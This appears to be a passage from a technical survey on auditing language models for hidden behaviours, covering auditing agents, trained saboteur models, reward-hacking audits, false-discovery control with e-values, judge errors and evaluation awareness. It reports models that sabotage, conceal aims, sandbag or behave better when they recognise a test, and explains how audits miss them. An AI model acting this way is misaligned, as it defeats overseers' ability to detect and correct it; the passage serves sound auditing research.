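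Batches help partly because more prompts are more likely to reveal an uncommon behaviour. If a behaviour shows up in 3% of varied prompts, ten prompts will produce at least one example 26% of the time, and a hundred will do so 95% of the time. In the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat.

A batch can also suggest a hypothesis the agent didn't have. Plain-chat agents rarely worked out that one model favours Anthropic researchers, since it behaves normally with everyone else. When scaffolded user sampling had this model write users' messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggested a hypothesis that expected information gain would not have supplied, and the agent tested it by comparing users from different AI companies. The agent found the behaviour in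 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, though both had been trained by supervised fine-tuning not to confess.

The comparison doesn't show that variety alone made the difference, because the 25,000-token limit excludes what the tools return. An agent with a scaffolded tool could therefore collect far more answers within the same limit. Haiku wrote the prompts either way, so the difference didn't come from a more capable model writing them. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test batches of ordinary chat messages. Their three scaffolded tools need control over the raw input, which many commercial interfaces don't offer. Meridian Labs turns prefilling off by default in Petri because many frontier models no longer allow it. An evaluator with only chat access could reasonably send a broad batch first and controlled contrasts afterwards, but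 AuditBench supports that plan only indirectly.

### Whether the agent calculates information gain

None of these agents calculates expected information gain. The AuditBench agent is instructed to rank its hypotheses and use controlled contrasts, which resembles choosing queries by expected information gain, but it doesn't assign priors or estimate how likely each answer is. Jao and Lampinen point out that in Petri, a language model chooses which branch to pursue by reading the text.

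The calculation would help an agent order its queries. Suppose the agent has seen a model lavish praise on an Anthropic researcher. It assigns 45% probability to the hypothesis that the model praises only Anthropic researchers, 45% to all AI researchers and 10% to everyone. Assume again that the model praises 90% of the time when a hypothesis predicts praise and 10% otherwise. A query from an OpenAI researcher would then yield 0.53 bits of information on average, one from a user with no affiliation 0.21 bits, and another from an Anthropic researcher none. AuditBench's recipe includes all three kinds of query, so the agent would probably find the right hypothesis, but it has no way to tell that the OpenAI query is more than twice as informative as the one with no affiliation.

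Jao and Lampinen did add an explicit calculation to an audit, though of a different quantity. They define the value of a point in the conversation as

V_t = r_t + 0.9 · V_{t+1},

where r_t is the judge's score at that turn, from 0 to 1. If the only misbehaviour comes three turns later and scores 0.8, the present value is 0.9³ × 0.8, or 0.58. A simple linear formula learns to predict this value from the target's activations. At each turn, the auditor proposes two continuations for each of four conversations, and the program keeps the four with the highest predicted values. On 18 behaviours and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, this raised the peak score by roughly 50% compared with Petri audits that used as many tokens. Keeping four conversations at random also beat Petri, so some of the gain comes from exploring several paths at once. But the value is expected misbehaviour, not information,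 so like expected improvement it favours conversations that are certain to succeed.

Research on scientific experiments gives some idea of how well language models choose informative queries without calculating how informative each one would be. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had models choose experiments in genetics and chemistry. The models did equally well when the researchers randomly shuffled the results, so they were not learning from them. Newer models do better. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced its uncertainty more than a fixed design or a standard optimisation method did. A program that computed expected information gain was more accurate than Gemini, but it could also simulate the experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), choosing biology experiments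 by computed information gain yielded about 2.5 times as much information as letting the best prompted model choose them, though the leading methods tied on one dataset.

Current models therefore seem to do more than imitate, but a calculation still finds information they miss. The two can be combined, as in *BED-LLM*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also has the model propose questions and an outside program score them. An auditing agent could have its own shortlist of questions scored the same way, if it could estimate how a model with each disposition would answer.

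### A blind audit of saboteurs

AuditBench tests a small model working alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter, human-led version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

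The researcher got all five right, with more than 97% confidence in each saboteur and less than 50% suspicion of each benign model. In the automated agent's summary and average scores, only one saboteur stood out, the one trained on the most blatant sabotage. For the other two, the judge had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but the summary left them out and they barely moved the averages. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07. The benign models also misbehaved erratically more often than the released Sonnet 4.5 does, which added noise. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the judge had marked as bizarre, and anyone running such an audit should do the same before relying on an average.

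Petri brought out blatant sabotage even in models that showed it less than 1% of the time on ordinary users' coding tasks. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these models to hide it, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". A model trained to conceal its aims, or one that behaved well whenever it noticed a test, would be harder to catch. On AuditBench's hardest group, an auditing agent's success rate averaged only 22.2% across tools, though it had no human help and had to name the behaviour, which is harder than sorting five models into two groups.

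### How the auditor's context changes the result

An audit also depends on what the evaluator gives the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri in October 2026 to test coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Some auditors received no extra material, while others could browse a real codebase or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. The table gives the average score on Petri's 1–10 scale, mostly from 20 audits per cell.

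| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Scores for the same target, Grok 4.5, range from 1.3 to 9.1. Even with no extra material, switching auditors changes the score from 1.7 to 4.8.

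The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase, probably by giving the auditor ideas for scenarios that tempt a model to cheat. The record of the target's past behaviour added little. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking in different terms, but a codebase still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. They could not tell whether the codebase made the auditor less inventive or made the setting more realistic, so that the target behaved better. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions.

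Slater and colleagues recommend pilot runs with several auditor models. An evaluator who needs one example of a behaviour can give the auditor anything that might help, including descriptions of how other models were caught. An evaluator comparing two target models has to keep the auditor, its instructions and its materials the same for both, and should repeat the comparison with a second auditor before concluding that one model behaves better.

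## Checking that a reported pattern is real

A developer repairing a model needs to know which of the patterns an auditing agent reports are real. AuditBench's success rate doesn't help, because it doesn't account for wrong predictions.

### Why a search turns up false patterns

Suppose a target model praises 20% of mediocre essays, whoever sends them. An evaluator who doesn't know this tries 20 details about the user, such as a profession or a mood, with ten essays for each. The model has a 3% chance of praising at least five of the ten essays for any one detail, and a 49% chance of doing so for at least one of the 20. If that detail is that the user is a nurse, the evaluator might wrongly report that the model flatters nurses.

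The ten essays from nurses can't confirm this, because the evaluator picked nurses for their high count on those same essays. Recounting them would give five compliments again, while ten new essays would contain about two. The problem is harder to see with an auditing agent, which often reads the answers before forming a hypothesis to fit them. It may write down only three hypotheses, but different answers would have suggested different ones, so nobody can say how many it effectively tried.

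The usual way to check a pattern is to look for it in data that wasn't used to find it, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends to scientists. This held-back data becomes less reliable if it is reused. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates on synthetic data how repeated checks lead an analyst to fit its quirks. Checking is easier for evaluators of a live model, because they can send new queries for every hypothesis. Madras and colleagues point out that these evaluators are limited by the number of queries they can send rather than by a fixed dataset.

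### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real. To make this precise, Madras and colleagues attach a null hypothesis to each pattern, which is a statement that the behaviour is absent. One of their examples is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. Reporting a pattern means rejecting its null hypothesis. If R is the set of reported patterns and N is the set of patterns whose null hypothesis is true, then

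FDR = E[ |N ∩ R| / max(|R|, 1) ].

If two of the ten patterns an investigation reports are false, its percentage of false patterns is 20%. The false discovery rate is the average of that percentage over many investigations. You can't tell from it which patterns are false, and it doesn't count real patterns the evaluator missed, so a method that never reports anything has a perfect rate of zero.

Madras and colleagues measured this rate on five tasks. Two were about which dishes lead a text model to write a shorter recipe in English than in French, and which contested topics it discusses without hedging words. The other three were about what colour image generators make cats, how often they draw people as right-handed, and whether they can complete a pattern by mirroring its left half. Nobody has a list of the true patterns in these models, so the researchers tried to reproduce each reported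 pattern with 100 new queries and calculated a p-value for each. False patterns should give a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so the researchers estimated the share of false patterns by doubling the share of p-values above 0.5.

They tried five common ways of searching with a language model, none of which included a statistical test. One was to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour, and the most adaptive involved keeping a research log like the AuditBench agent's. Averaged over the tasks, the methods' false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. Individual results varied more. An agent that wrote edge-case prompts for the recipe task had a rate of 0.83 when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.08 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

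Some of the false reports sound plausible. The agent with the research log reported that one image generator's accuracy fell below 90% when it had to complete half-masked Chinese characters, but the generator got 95 out of 100 new probes right. The same generator has a real weakness with symbols stacked in a column, where it got 70 out of 100 right.

### E-values

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model praises at most 20% of professors' essays. In a test on 20 new essays by professors, it praises nine. At a rate of 20%, it would praise nine or more 1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.01.

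The evaluator may want to send another batch and pool the evidence, but p-values can't simply be multiplied. If the null hypothesis is true, the product of two p-values is 0.04 or less about 17% of the time. Two batches with p-values of 0.2 each are therefore not significant at the 5% level, even though their product is 0.04.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe a measure of evidence that does multiply. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that don't favour the bettor if that hypothesis is true. A payout of $100 or more would then happen by luck at most 1% of the time. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

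E = κ · p^(κ−1),

where the evaluator chooses κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives 0.5 × 0.01^(−0.5) = 5. A p-value of 0.25 gives 1, which leaves the stake unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

Each new batch is another bet with no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true, so the evaluator can stake the entire previous payout on it. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 give a payout of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The evaluator can look at the total after each batch and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value. The drawback is a smaller payout from each batch. For a p-value of 0.01, this conversion gives only 5, while the upper limit for any conversion is 1/p, or 100.

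To decide which patterns to report, Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, propose a rule called e-BH. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, the evaluator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k · E_[k] / K ≥ 1/α,

where E_[k] is the k-th largest e-value. The evaluator then reports the top k patterns. For a pool of 20 hypotheses and a target of 10%, k · E_[k] has to reach 200. If one hypothesis has an e-value of 125 and the others are near 1, the evaluator reports nothing. If two have an e-value of 125, then 2 × 125 = 250, and the evaluator reports both.

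Evidence for one pattern can help another get reported because the rule controls the share of reported patterns that are false, and one false pattern is a smaller share of a longer list. When the rule reports k of the K candidate patterns, each reported pattern has an e-value E of at least K/(αk). Each false one therefore adds 1/k to the false share, and 1/k is at most αE/K. There are at most K false patterns and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

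This argument holds even when the hypotheses are not independent, which matters in an audit because "flatters professors" and "flatters academics" will tend to succeed or fail together. The older Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which uses p-values, is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate only under certain kinds of dependence. However, e-BH is conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it misses real patterns.

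### From a two-phase check to DISCO

The simplest way to use e-BH is as a wrapper around an existing search. Madras and colleagues let each method use half its queries to find hypotheses. They divided the other half equally among those hypotheses, ran a statistical test on the new answers, and applied e-BH. On the recipe task, which allowed 900 queries, ten hypotheses would get 45 test queries each. The wrapper brought average false discovery rates down to around the 10% target but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. In a few cases the false discovery rate stayed well above the target, reaching 29% for self-description on the handedness task. The researchers suspect some of those hypotheses were too loosely worded to test properly.

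Part of the loss arises because the evaluator has to fix K in advance. If the evaluator allows for 20 hypotheses but tests only eight, a single e-value of 125 still falls short of 200. With K set to eight, the requirement would be 80, and the pattern would pass. DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened e-processes) is the researchers' way of using the number actually tested. In each round:

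1. A language model, the selector, chooses a hypothesis that is already under test or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent fixes the statistical test and the null rate before anyone writes a query. Both stay the same in later rounds.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of queries. It sees the hypothesis and the earlier queries to avoid, but no answers.
4. The agent sends the queries, labels the answers and computes a p-value. The program converts this to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total.
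5. The program stops testing a hypothesis when its total reaches 50 or falls below 0.99, or after three rounds.

When the budget runs out, the program applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

The selector is shown only the wording of the hypotheses, how often each has been tested, and whether each total is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50. It is not shown the target's answers or past queries, though the proof would allow past queries. Without this restriction, a selector could stop proposing new hypotheses once a false one reached 45 by luck, which would keep K small and make the lucky result easier to report. The proof of e-BH fails if K depends on luck in this way. With the restriction, K carries no information about where a false hypothesis's total lies within its range, and the researchers can calculate its expected value by simulation and adjust the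 target level to match. There is still a small risk that a false hypothesis reaches 50 by chance, so the guarantee held with a probability of about 97% on average in their experiments.

The table compares some of the methods at equal budgets. The "fixed pool" method tests hypotheses in rounds, as DISCO does, but sets K in advance and gives the selector access to everything.

| Method | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries per run, text | False discovery rate, images | True discoveries per run, images |
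|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Research log | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| Research log with wrapper | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Fixed pool | 0.01 | 4.4 | below 0.01 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | below 0.01 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

DISCO found more true patterns than the research log, which had no error control. Its row averages the version described above with one that shows the selector everything and accepts a weaker guarantee. Hiding the answers didn't reduce the number of true patterns found. The restricted version found 8.9 per run on text, compared with 5.3 for the unrestricted version, and the two were about equal on images. But on the mirroring task, DISCO found only about one true pattern per run, while the research log found 2.3.

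A much simpler rule, which reports any hypothesis as soon as its running total passes 10, also did well. It found 7.9 true patterns per run on text and 5.9 on images, with a false discovery rate of about 0.01. But this rule only limits the chance of error for each hypothesis separately. In simulations, where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the target. An audit for a hidden disposition probably resembles those simulations more than the recipe task, since most of an auditor's guesses will be wrong.

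### What the guarantee leaves open

All five tasks were mild, and in each case the researchers told the agent what kind of pattern to look for. They did not test DISCO on a model that conceals a harmful disposition.

A confirmed pattern can also be weaker than it sounds. On the recipe task, the null hypothesis was that the English recipe is shorter at most 10% of the time. If the true rate for desserts is 20%, a large enough test will confirm the pattern, even though the English recipe isn't shorter for four out of five desserts. Reports should therefore give the estimated rate and the null rate along with the verdict.

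A replication confirms a pattern only for queries written in the same way as those tested. In these experiments, the same model generated the queries for both the search and the replication, so a pattern could depend on how that model phrases a request. An evaluator can repeat the test with a second prompt generator or with real user prompts. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a more systematic method, in which an agent derives several concrete implications from one hypothesis, tries to refute each, and combines the results as e-values. Madras and colleagues chose not to use this method because many behavioural claims are hard to break down into such implications.

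The proof also assumes that the target's answer depends on the current query and not on earlier ones. This holds for a fixed model that starts each conversation afresh, but not for an agent that keeps notes between tasks.

### Errors of the judge

New queries don't correct a judge's mistakes. If the judge counts formal politeness as praise, and the model is more formal with professors, every new batch will seem to confirm that the model flatters professors. This problem hardly arose in Madras and colleagues' text tasks, because simple programs counted the words and hedges. A judge is far more likely to make mistakes when scoring flattery or harm.

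A judge has a sensitivity s, the share of real cases it catches, and a specificity c, the share of other answers it correctly passes over. If the true rate is r, then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the measured rate is on average

m = r · s + (1 − r) · (1 − c).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of flattery and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. A model that flatters 1% of the time will then measure 5.85%, and one that flatters twice as often will measure 6.7%. For rare behaviours, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false alarms dominate the error. Solving the equation for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes as

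r = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For the first model, this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%. The evaluator can estimate s and c from a sample of answers that people have labelled.

The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with a judge of low sensitivity. You can infer little about the true rate from a measured rate near zero, and a measured rate of 10% implied a true rate of 29% to 56%. The correction is also inaccurate if the judge makes different errors on the labelled sample than in the investigation, which is likely when a search has produced unusual answers.

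In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. These figures describe responses that one judge had already flagged, as the results of an automated search would be, and don't measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary output. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and kept the response that a judge rated most likely to be harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false successes. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

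Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests. The measured success rates for the two target models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one and 5.0% for the other. The judges also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Some counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and others required a plausible harm. One looked only at the response, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

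The problem persists with newer judges. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour harmful in 46.0% of scenarios, while GPT-5.6 judged it harmful in 23.6%. The same judges rated Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour harmful in 16.4% and 19.6% of scenarios, respectively. These results are consistent with each judge being more lenient towards its own developer's models, but four target models are too few to establish that.

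Wan and colleagues advise researchers to write down what counts as a success, pick a judge that applies that definition, and check the judge against a small labelled sample. They also recommend reporting the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and repeating important comparisons with another judge. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a model from another family as the second judge, on 250 to 300 answers for each of four measures. Agreement was between 0.88 and 0.99, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the comparisons between models came out the same.

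A second judge is easy to add but can't replace human labels, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The number of labels the evaluator needs depends on the claim. If people label 200 answers as harmless and the judge wrongly flags two of them, its false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. That is precise enough to confirm that a model praises 80% of professors' essays and 20% of other people's, but not to confirm a behaviour that appears in 0.5% of answers.

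## How recognition of the test corrupts the information

New queries and careful judging protect an evaluator from lucky results and grading errors, but not from a target model that behaves differently in tests than in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may also behave worse, because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

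### Adding recognition to the response model

An evaluator can represent the problem with a hidden variable for whether the target recognises a query as a test. If r is the probability of recognition, the response model becomes

P(y | x, h) = r · P(y | x, h, recognised) + (1 − r) · P(y | x, h, not recognised).

Suppose the evaluator has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the target is a clean model that misbehaves on 2% of queries, whether or not it recognises the test. Under the second, it is a conditional model that misbehaves on 50% of queries when it doesn't recognise the test and on 2% when it does. The evaluator sends ten queries and gets ten clean answers.

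A clean model would produce this result with probability 0.98^10, or 0.817. An evaluator who ignores recognition calculates that a conditional model would produce it with probability 0.5^10, or 0.001, and so puts the probability that the model is conditional at 0.1%.

Now suppose the target recognises 95% of such queries. If it recognises each query independently, the conditional model misbehaves on 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4% of them. The probability of ten clean answers is then 0.956^10 = 0.638, and the correct posterior is 0.638 / (0.638 + 0.817) = 44%. The target might instead recognise either all ten queries or none, because they share a conversation or a telltale format. The probability of ten clean answers is then 0.95 × 0.817 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.776, and the posterior is 49%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

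| Chance of recognition | Conditional model after ten clean answers, independent recognition | The same, one recognition for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 33% |
| 95% | 44% | 49% |

More queries help only when the model's recognition of each query is independent of the others. With 95% recognition, it then takes 119 clean answers to bring the probability of the conditional model below 5%, though an evaluator who ignores recognition would think five are enough. If recognizing one query means recognizing them all, no number of clean answers brings the probability below 48.7%.

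Recognition also makes misbehaviour weaker evidence. Someone who ignores recognition would treat one bad answer as 25 times as likely from the conditional model, and would raise the probability that they are testing that model from 50% to 96%. If the model recognises the test 95% of the time, the answer is only 2.2 times as likely, and the probability should rise to 69%.

The 95% is only an illustration, but a high rate is plausible for ordinary tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional safety tests as generally recognisable, and found that models showed far more awareness of being tested in them than in real use.

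### Why choosing better queries can make this worse

An evaluator who leaves recognition out of the response model will also score queries wrongly. Suppose they can send either a contrived prompt or an ordinary one. The conditional model misbehaves 50% of the time on the contrived prompt if it suspects nothing, and 20% of the time on the ordinary prompt. The clean model misbehaves 2% of the time on both.

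| | Contrived prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognition | 95% | 10% |
| Expected information, ignoring recognition | 0.256 bits | 0.068 bits |
| Expected information, including recognition | 0.003 bits | 0.059 bits |

The procedure that does not account for recognition scores the contrived prompt nearly four times as high as the ordinary one, although the ordinary one is about 17 times as informative. It would keep sending the contrived prompt, and its confidence would rise with each clean answer.

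This is likely in practice because the prompts that best separate hypotheses tend to be unusual. They isolate one cue, combine cues that rarely occur together, or offer a temptation that few real users would. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios in which an AI agent has a chance to act against its employer, and found that awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. This is only indirect support, since those scenarios were not chosen for their expected information.

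A long series of questions can also reveal that it is a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4 described itself more favorably. On a five-point scale, its average score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02, and its scores for conscientiousness, openness and other well-regarded traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average shift was 1.2 times the standard deviation of people's scores.

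GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues sent GPT-4 a single question and told it that this was a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as with five questions. This suggests that the shift comes from recognising the survey rather than from another effect of larger batches, such as a pull towards consistency. Rewording the items so that agreement meant the opposite roughly halved the bias, so a habit of agreeing explains only part of it.

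These models are now several generations old. A later review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), describes a similar result for values. Models avoided expressing less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

An evaluator can avoid this accumulation by sending each question in a new conversation. The adaptive test still works, because the program that picks the next question stores the earlier answers even though the target can't see them. New conversations won't help if every question has the same telltale format. Auditing agents have a harder problem, because they rely on long conversations in which each message responds to the last.

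### Testing an agent that is trying to pass

Economists have studied adaptive tests of people who know they are being examined. In *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018), an examiner assigns tasks one at a time, choosing each based on earlier results, and then passes or fails the agent. Only the agent knows which of several types it is, some good and some bad. Each type has a maximum probability of success on each task. The agent can lower that probability by making less effort, and cares only about passing.

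If every agent always made full effort, the examiner could rely on a result that David Blackwell proved in 1953. One task is more informative than another if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. When one task is more informative than all the others, the examiner should always assign it.

Deb and Stewart prove that this still holds for a strategic agent if no bad type has a higher maximum success rate than a good type on any task, a condition they call group monotonicity. The agent's best strategy is then full effort, and the examiner should pass anyone whose number of successes exceeds a cutoff.

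Their counterexample has a single round, two good types and one bad type.

| Type | Prior probability | Maximum success rate, task 1 | Maximum success rate, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, first kind | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Good, second kind | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Bad | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Task 1 is more informative. On average, good types succeed at it 38% of the time and the bad type 40%, so failure is slight evidence of a good type. If all agents made an honest effort, the examiner should pass those who fail the task. The good agents who pass would then make up 31% of all agents and the bad ones 30%, a net gain of 1 point. But if the examiner passes agents for failing, every type will fail on purpose, so the examiner will pass everyone and gain nothing. Rewarding success instead produces a net loss of 1 point. With task 2, the examiner can reward success, which nobody can fake. Good agents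 who pass then make up 20.5% of all agents and bad ones 20%. This gain of half a point is the best available, even though task 2 is less informative.

Deb and Stewart also prove a partial converse. Whenever a bad type outperforms a good type on some task, there are circumstances in which the examiner should not always assign that task, even though it is the more informative of the two available. Over several rounds, an agent may also deliberately fail a task so that later ones are easier. Their example is a job candidate who pretends not to know something to avoid a damaging line of questions. Similarly, a model that hides its abilities could fail early questions in an adaptive test and receive easier ones.

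Group monotonicity isn't enough to make a safety test useful. Once the conditional model from the first example recognises the test, it gives clean answers 98% of the time, as often as the clean model does. Group monotonicity still holds as a tie, so the theorem applies, but the query carries no information. An evaluator who suspects a strategic target should therefore score each query by how a bad model would answer if it were trying to pass. The theory assumes that the agent knows the rules of the test and cares about the verdict, which may not be true of a language model.

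### Audits that remain valid if the model changes

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines how many queries it takes to rule out a similar kind of deception by a company. An auditor wants to measure a property of the company's model, such as the gap between two groups' loan approval rates. The auditor knows the general class of models it belongs to, for example all linear classifiers. After the audit, the company may switch to any model in that class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the property's value for every such model is within ε of the auditor's estimate.

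Random sampling doesn't meet this standard. Yan and Zhang describe a class of models that includes every combination of decisions on one group's applicants. Suppose the group has 200 applicants, the model rejects everyone in the other group, and the auditor samples 100 of the 200. If the model approves 60 of the 100 sampled, the auditor estimates a gap of 60 points. The company can then reject all 100 applicants the auditor didn't ask about, which makes the gap 30 points, or approve them all, which makes it 80.

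To find the gap within 10 points whatever the company does, the auditor has to query 160 of the 200 applicants. The 40 others can then change the gap by no more than 20 points, and the auditor reports the middle of that range. In general, the number of queries needed is given by a recursion over the set V of models that fit the answers so far:

Cost(V) = 0 if the property varies by at most 2ε across V, and otherwise 1 + min_x max_y Cost(V after answer y to query x).

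The auditor picks the query whose worst possible answer leaves the fewest queries still to make. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. This method needs at most on the order of (1/ε²) · ln|H| queries, where |H| is the number of models in the class, while random sampling needs about 1/ε² to measure a model that stays the same. Finding the best query takes too much computation to be practical, so they also give a randomised method that needs nearly as few queries.

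Structure in the class can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For some linear classifiers, learning the whole model takes fewer queries than estimating the gap by random sampling. But Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that the number of queries grows with the difficulty of reconstructing the model. They consider the requirement to keep all those answers unchanged too restrictive for general use, because a company could then hardly update its model.

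For a language model, this would take an impractical number of queries. Even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, an evaluator who assumed nothing about how it generalises would have to query 90% of the 9.8 million feature combinations counted earlier to guarantee an estimate of the rate to within 5 percentage points. A model that recognises tests poses the same difficulty even if nobody replaces it, because its answers to the evaluator needn't resemble its answers to anyone else. Random sampling is valid again if the model can't distinguish the sampled queries from the rest.

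Philosophers call a disposition masked when something blocks its display without removing it, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking when dropped. They call it finkish when the test itself removes it. In C. B. Martin's (1994) example, a device cuts the current in a live wire whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire is live only until someone tests it. A model with fixed parameters that behaves well because it recognises a test has a masked disposition to behave badly. A provider that detects an audit and sends the auditor's queries to a better-behaved model creates something closer to a finkish disposition. An evaluator may be able to remove a mask. When a model's reasoning hid the effects of harmful training, Kaplan uncovered them by switching the reasoning off. With a finkish disposition, the evaluator has to avoid triggering the mechanism, because the disposition is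 gone once the mechanism acts.

### Whether models act on what they recognise

Some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested and observe its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then much less often mentioned that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that misbehaviour increased only in some cases.

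Recognising a test can make one model more compliant with harmful requests and another less. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered models' activations towards or away from awareness of a test. On a set of harmful requests, 23% of QwQ's answers showed awareness without steering, and steering could lower that share to zero or raise it to 55%. Steering towards awareness raised QwQ's compliance with harmful tasks presented as real from 36% to 56%, perhaps because it treated the task as an exercise. In Qwen3, steering away from awareness raised compliance from 20% to 42%. A tester who ignored recognition would therefore overestimate the danger from QwQ and underestimate the danger from Qwen3.

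Steering may also change behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then fixed these neurons at the level they usually had in the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests. But its refusal rate fell even on questions where it had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered the rate only to 54.5%.

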